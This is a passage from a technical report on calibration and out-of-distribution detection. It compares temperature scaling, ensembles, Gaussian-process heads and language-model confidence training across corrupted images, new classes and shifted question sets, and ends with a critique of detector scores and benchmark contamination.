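Temperature scaling helped on both image collections, but ensembles were clearly better under the harsher corruptions. Size alone doesn't explain their advantage, since single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated than the originals. Five members gave most of the benefit of larger ensembles. On the advertising data, temperature scaling made calibration worse. Ensembles had a slightly worse ECE than an ordinary network there, but the best median Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities).

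The ranking of the methods changed again for inputs from new classes. When Ovadia and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 networks on images of house numbers, temperature scaling produced the most spread-out predictions. A higher temperature spreads every prediction, so this result doesn't show that the method distinguished house numbers from familiar images. A test on bacterial DNA, which mixed ten known classes of bacteria with 60 unknown ones, was harder for every method. Even the best method was right on fewer than 65% of the inputs to which it gave at least 90% confidence.

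In *Beyond Accuracy* (August 2026), Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues found much the same weakness in recalibration, and less benefit from ensembles. They took 16 image encoders, most of them pretrained, kept their weights fixed, and trained a linear classifier on each one's features. They fitted the temperature on 400 clean satellite or aerial images and then added artificial cloud. At the third of five cloud levels, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%. Temperature scaling changed the ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 for encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial images, and from 0.241 to 0.251 for those pretrained on ordinary photographs.

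Ensembles of five linear classifiers helped somewhat at this level but still left large errors. With one encoder, Prithvi, the ensemble lowered the ECE by 0.026 at the third level and raised it by 0.027 at the fifth. This is a weak test of ensembles. All five members receive the same features, and the loss of a linear classifier has no separate minima where different training runs could end up, so their predictions differ little. Ovadia and colleagues instead trained whole networks separately. Roschewitz and colleagues combined three classifiers drawn at random from a pool of different architectures, and these ensembles were better calibrated under shift than their members with every recalibration method.

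Roschewitz and colleagues also found that recalibrating each ensemble member before averaging gave better results under shift than recalibrating the average. Adding textures to the fit helped single networks but often made ensembles worse, plausibly because averaging already lowers confidence and the textures then lower it too far.

Lehmann and colleagues got the largest improvement by replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process. This roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. Their Gaussian process has a linear kernel, so it is equivalent to a linear classifier with a Gaussian distribution over its weights. This is much like the last-layer method described earlier, which similarly worsens calibration on familiar inputs.

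The stability of the encoders' features may explain the overconfidence. On a similarity scale where 1 means corruption leaves the arrangement of the features unchanged, encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial images averaged about 0.82 and the others 0.61. If the features hardly change when clouds cover the ground, the classifier's confidence should hardly fall either. The evidence is only a correlation, and one encoder, Panopticon, had stable features but the fewest confident errors.

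The ranking of encoders by calibration on clean images was almost unrelated to their ranking under cloud (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.07). Refusing to answer on the least confident 10% of images stopped improving accuracy as the corruption became severe, because many of the errors were made with high confidence.

### Language models and video

Developers can train language models to state their confidence accurately in words. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to give one probability of success before it reasons about a question and another after it answers. Training rewards the first for matching the model's success rate over its attempts at that question, and the second for matching whether the particular answer is right.

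CoCA-lite, one of the methods they compared it with, provides a real example of good calibration without useful information. On mathematics problems, a 30-billion-parameter model trained with CoCA-lite had an ECE of 0.023, but its AUROC for distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones was 0.508, where 0.5 is chance. The model was right 82.8% of the time, and always reporting 82.8% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.142, compared with the model's 0.143.

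The next table gives CALIBER's results for a model of the same size. Training used only mathematics problems, so the other three tests are shifted. The last column is the Brier score of a constant guess equal to the model's accuracy on that test, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Test | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 81.7% | 0.022 | 0.797 | 0.115 | 0.150 |
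| GPQA (science) | 58.0% | 0.025 | 0.731 | 0.205 | 0.244 |
| TriviaQA | 57.0% | 0.111 | 0.857 | 0.170 | 0.245 |
| SimpleQA (hard facts) | 4.9% | 0.399 | 0.673 | 0.214 | 0.047 |

Calibration carried over well to the science questions and fairly well to trivia. On SimpleQA, where the model was almost always wrong, its stated confidence was far too high, and a constant guess of 5% would have been much better. But choosing that guess requires knowing the accuracy first, the same obstacle Bahi met with graphs. Finlay and colleagues also swapped the two training targets, so that each confidence was trained on the other's target. This raised the ECE on all three shifted tests, for example from 0.025 to 0.143 on the science questions.

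Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, removed information from the input instead of changing its subject. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, answered 300 questions about videos with an ECE of 0.018. When Ortiz cut the number of frames from about 18 to 6, the model's median confidence stayed at 0.9. Ortiz concludes that the model's confidence doesn't reflect missing evidence. That seems too strong, because at the same confidence threshold the share of questions answered fell from 63.7% to 53.7%, while the error rate stayed at about 9%. Confidence therefore did fall on some questions, even though the median didn't change.

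### Three kinds of unfamiliar input

Corrupted images, inputs from new classes and points between modes require different predictions, so a method that does well on one kind of input may not do well on another. The table summarises the findings of the works discussed in this report for each kind, and a dash means that none of them reports a test.

| Method | Corrupted or shifted inputs | New classes | Midpoints |
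|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Helps mainly under mild shift | More spread-out predictions on house numbers | – |
| Temperature fitted with textures | Better under shift, often worse on familiar images | – | – |
| Uniform-posterior training | Lower accuracy on familiar classes in a new form | Large average gains, little on similar images | KL from 17.32 to 0.058 in five dimensions; failure in ten |
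| Distance-aware networks | Poor calibration | Good detection | – |
| Ensembles | Best on corrupted images in 2019 | Good detection | KL of 0.46 for an average of four published runs |

No published test appears to compare all these families on all three kinds of input. Ovadia and colleagues left out methods that train on known outliers because they doubted the comparison would be fair. Bitterwolf and colleagues include three ways of training on outliers but no ensembles or recalibration, and they measure only the detection of new classes. Park and Matsumoto compare their regularised model with other density models and with separate classifiers at the midpoint, but not with a temperature fit or a deliberately built ensemble.

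The study by Roschewitz and colleagues comes closest to a common test of the methods. Its textures have the same uniform labels as the outliers in uniform-posterior training, but these labels change only the recalibration, not the network's weights, so the result can't show how a network trained on such labels would behave. The study also tested a training method that softens the labels of familiar images and rewards spread-out predictions. Before recalibration, this method gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, but after recalibration no training loss was consistently better than ordinary cross-entropy. The method also pulls predictions towards uniform on the data itself rather than on inputs far from it.

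### Whether detectors answer the wrong question

Comparisons on new classes also depend on whether a detector's score measures unfamiliarity. Li and colleagues argue that most scores don't. Detectors based on a classifier's uncertainty treat uncertain inputs as unfamiliar, and detectors based on features do the same with inputs whose features are distant. They argue that both kinds would still make some errors however well the classifier was trained.

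The four-cluster example contains both kinds of error. At (10, 10), far outside the data, the exact posterior gives class A a probability of 1, so a detector that relies on a perfect classifier's uncertainty accepts this point. The second kind occurs with the earlier encoder that keeps only x₁ + x₂ if a new class appears around (4, 0). The new inputs have the same sum as those of class A, so no detector that uses these features can tell the two classes apart.

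Li and colleagues add that larger models, more data, estimates of epistemic uncertainty, outlier exposure and combinations of logits with features don't remove this mismatch. They are right about what such scores measure, but the scores can still be useful. A score can be strongly related to the right quantity without measuring it, as the large average gains from outlier exposure suggest. The critique is strongest where that relation breaks down, as with familiar but ambiguous images or new classes that resemble old ones.

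Two lines of work suggest partial answers, although neither was written in response to this problem. The first is to train a model explicitly to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar inputs and to report that distinction separately from the class, as is done with energy margins. This comes closer to what is needed, but the results depend on the outliers chosen for training. The second is to predict whether the classifier is wrong instead of whether the input is familiar. Zhou and colleagues train their second model to do this, because a shift may do no harm and a familiar input can still be misclassified. Predicting errors is usually more relevant to a user deciding whether to trust a particular answer, but it requires labelled examples from the new distribution.

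Benchmarks can also be at fault when the "unfamiliar" test set contains images of familiar classes. If 20% of the set were such images, a perfect detector would accept them as readily as any other familiar ones, so its AUROC would be 0.90 instead of 1, and its measured false positive rate would be 19% at 95% recall. A worse detector that reacted to the camera or the file format could get a higher score by rejecting the mislabelled images along with the rest. Differences of a few percentage points between methods therefore mean little until someone has checked the images. Removing exact duplicates, as Hendrycks and colleagues did for their training outliers, doesn't solve the whole problem, because class boundaries can be unclear. For example, CIFAR-10 has a class for trucks and CIFAR-100 has one for pickup trucks, and a detector that accepts a pickup as a truck has arguably made no mistake.
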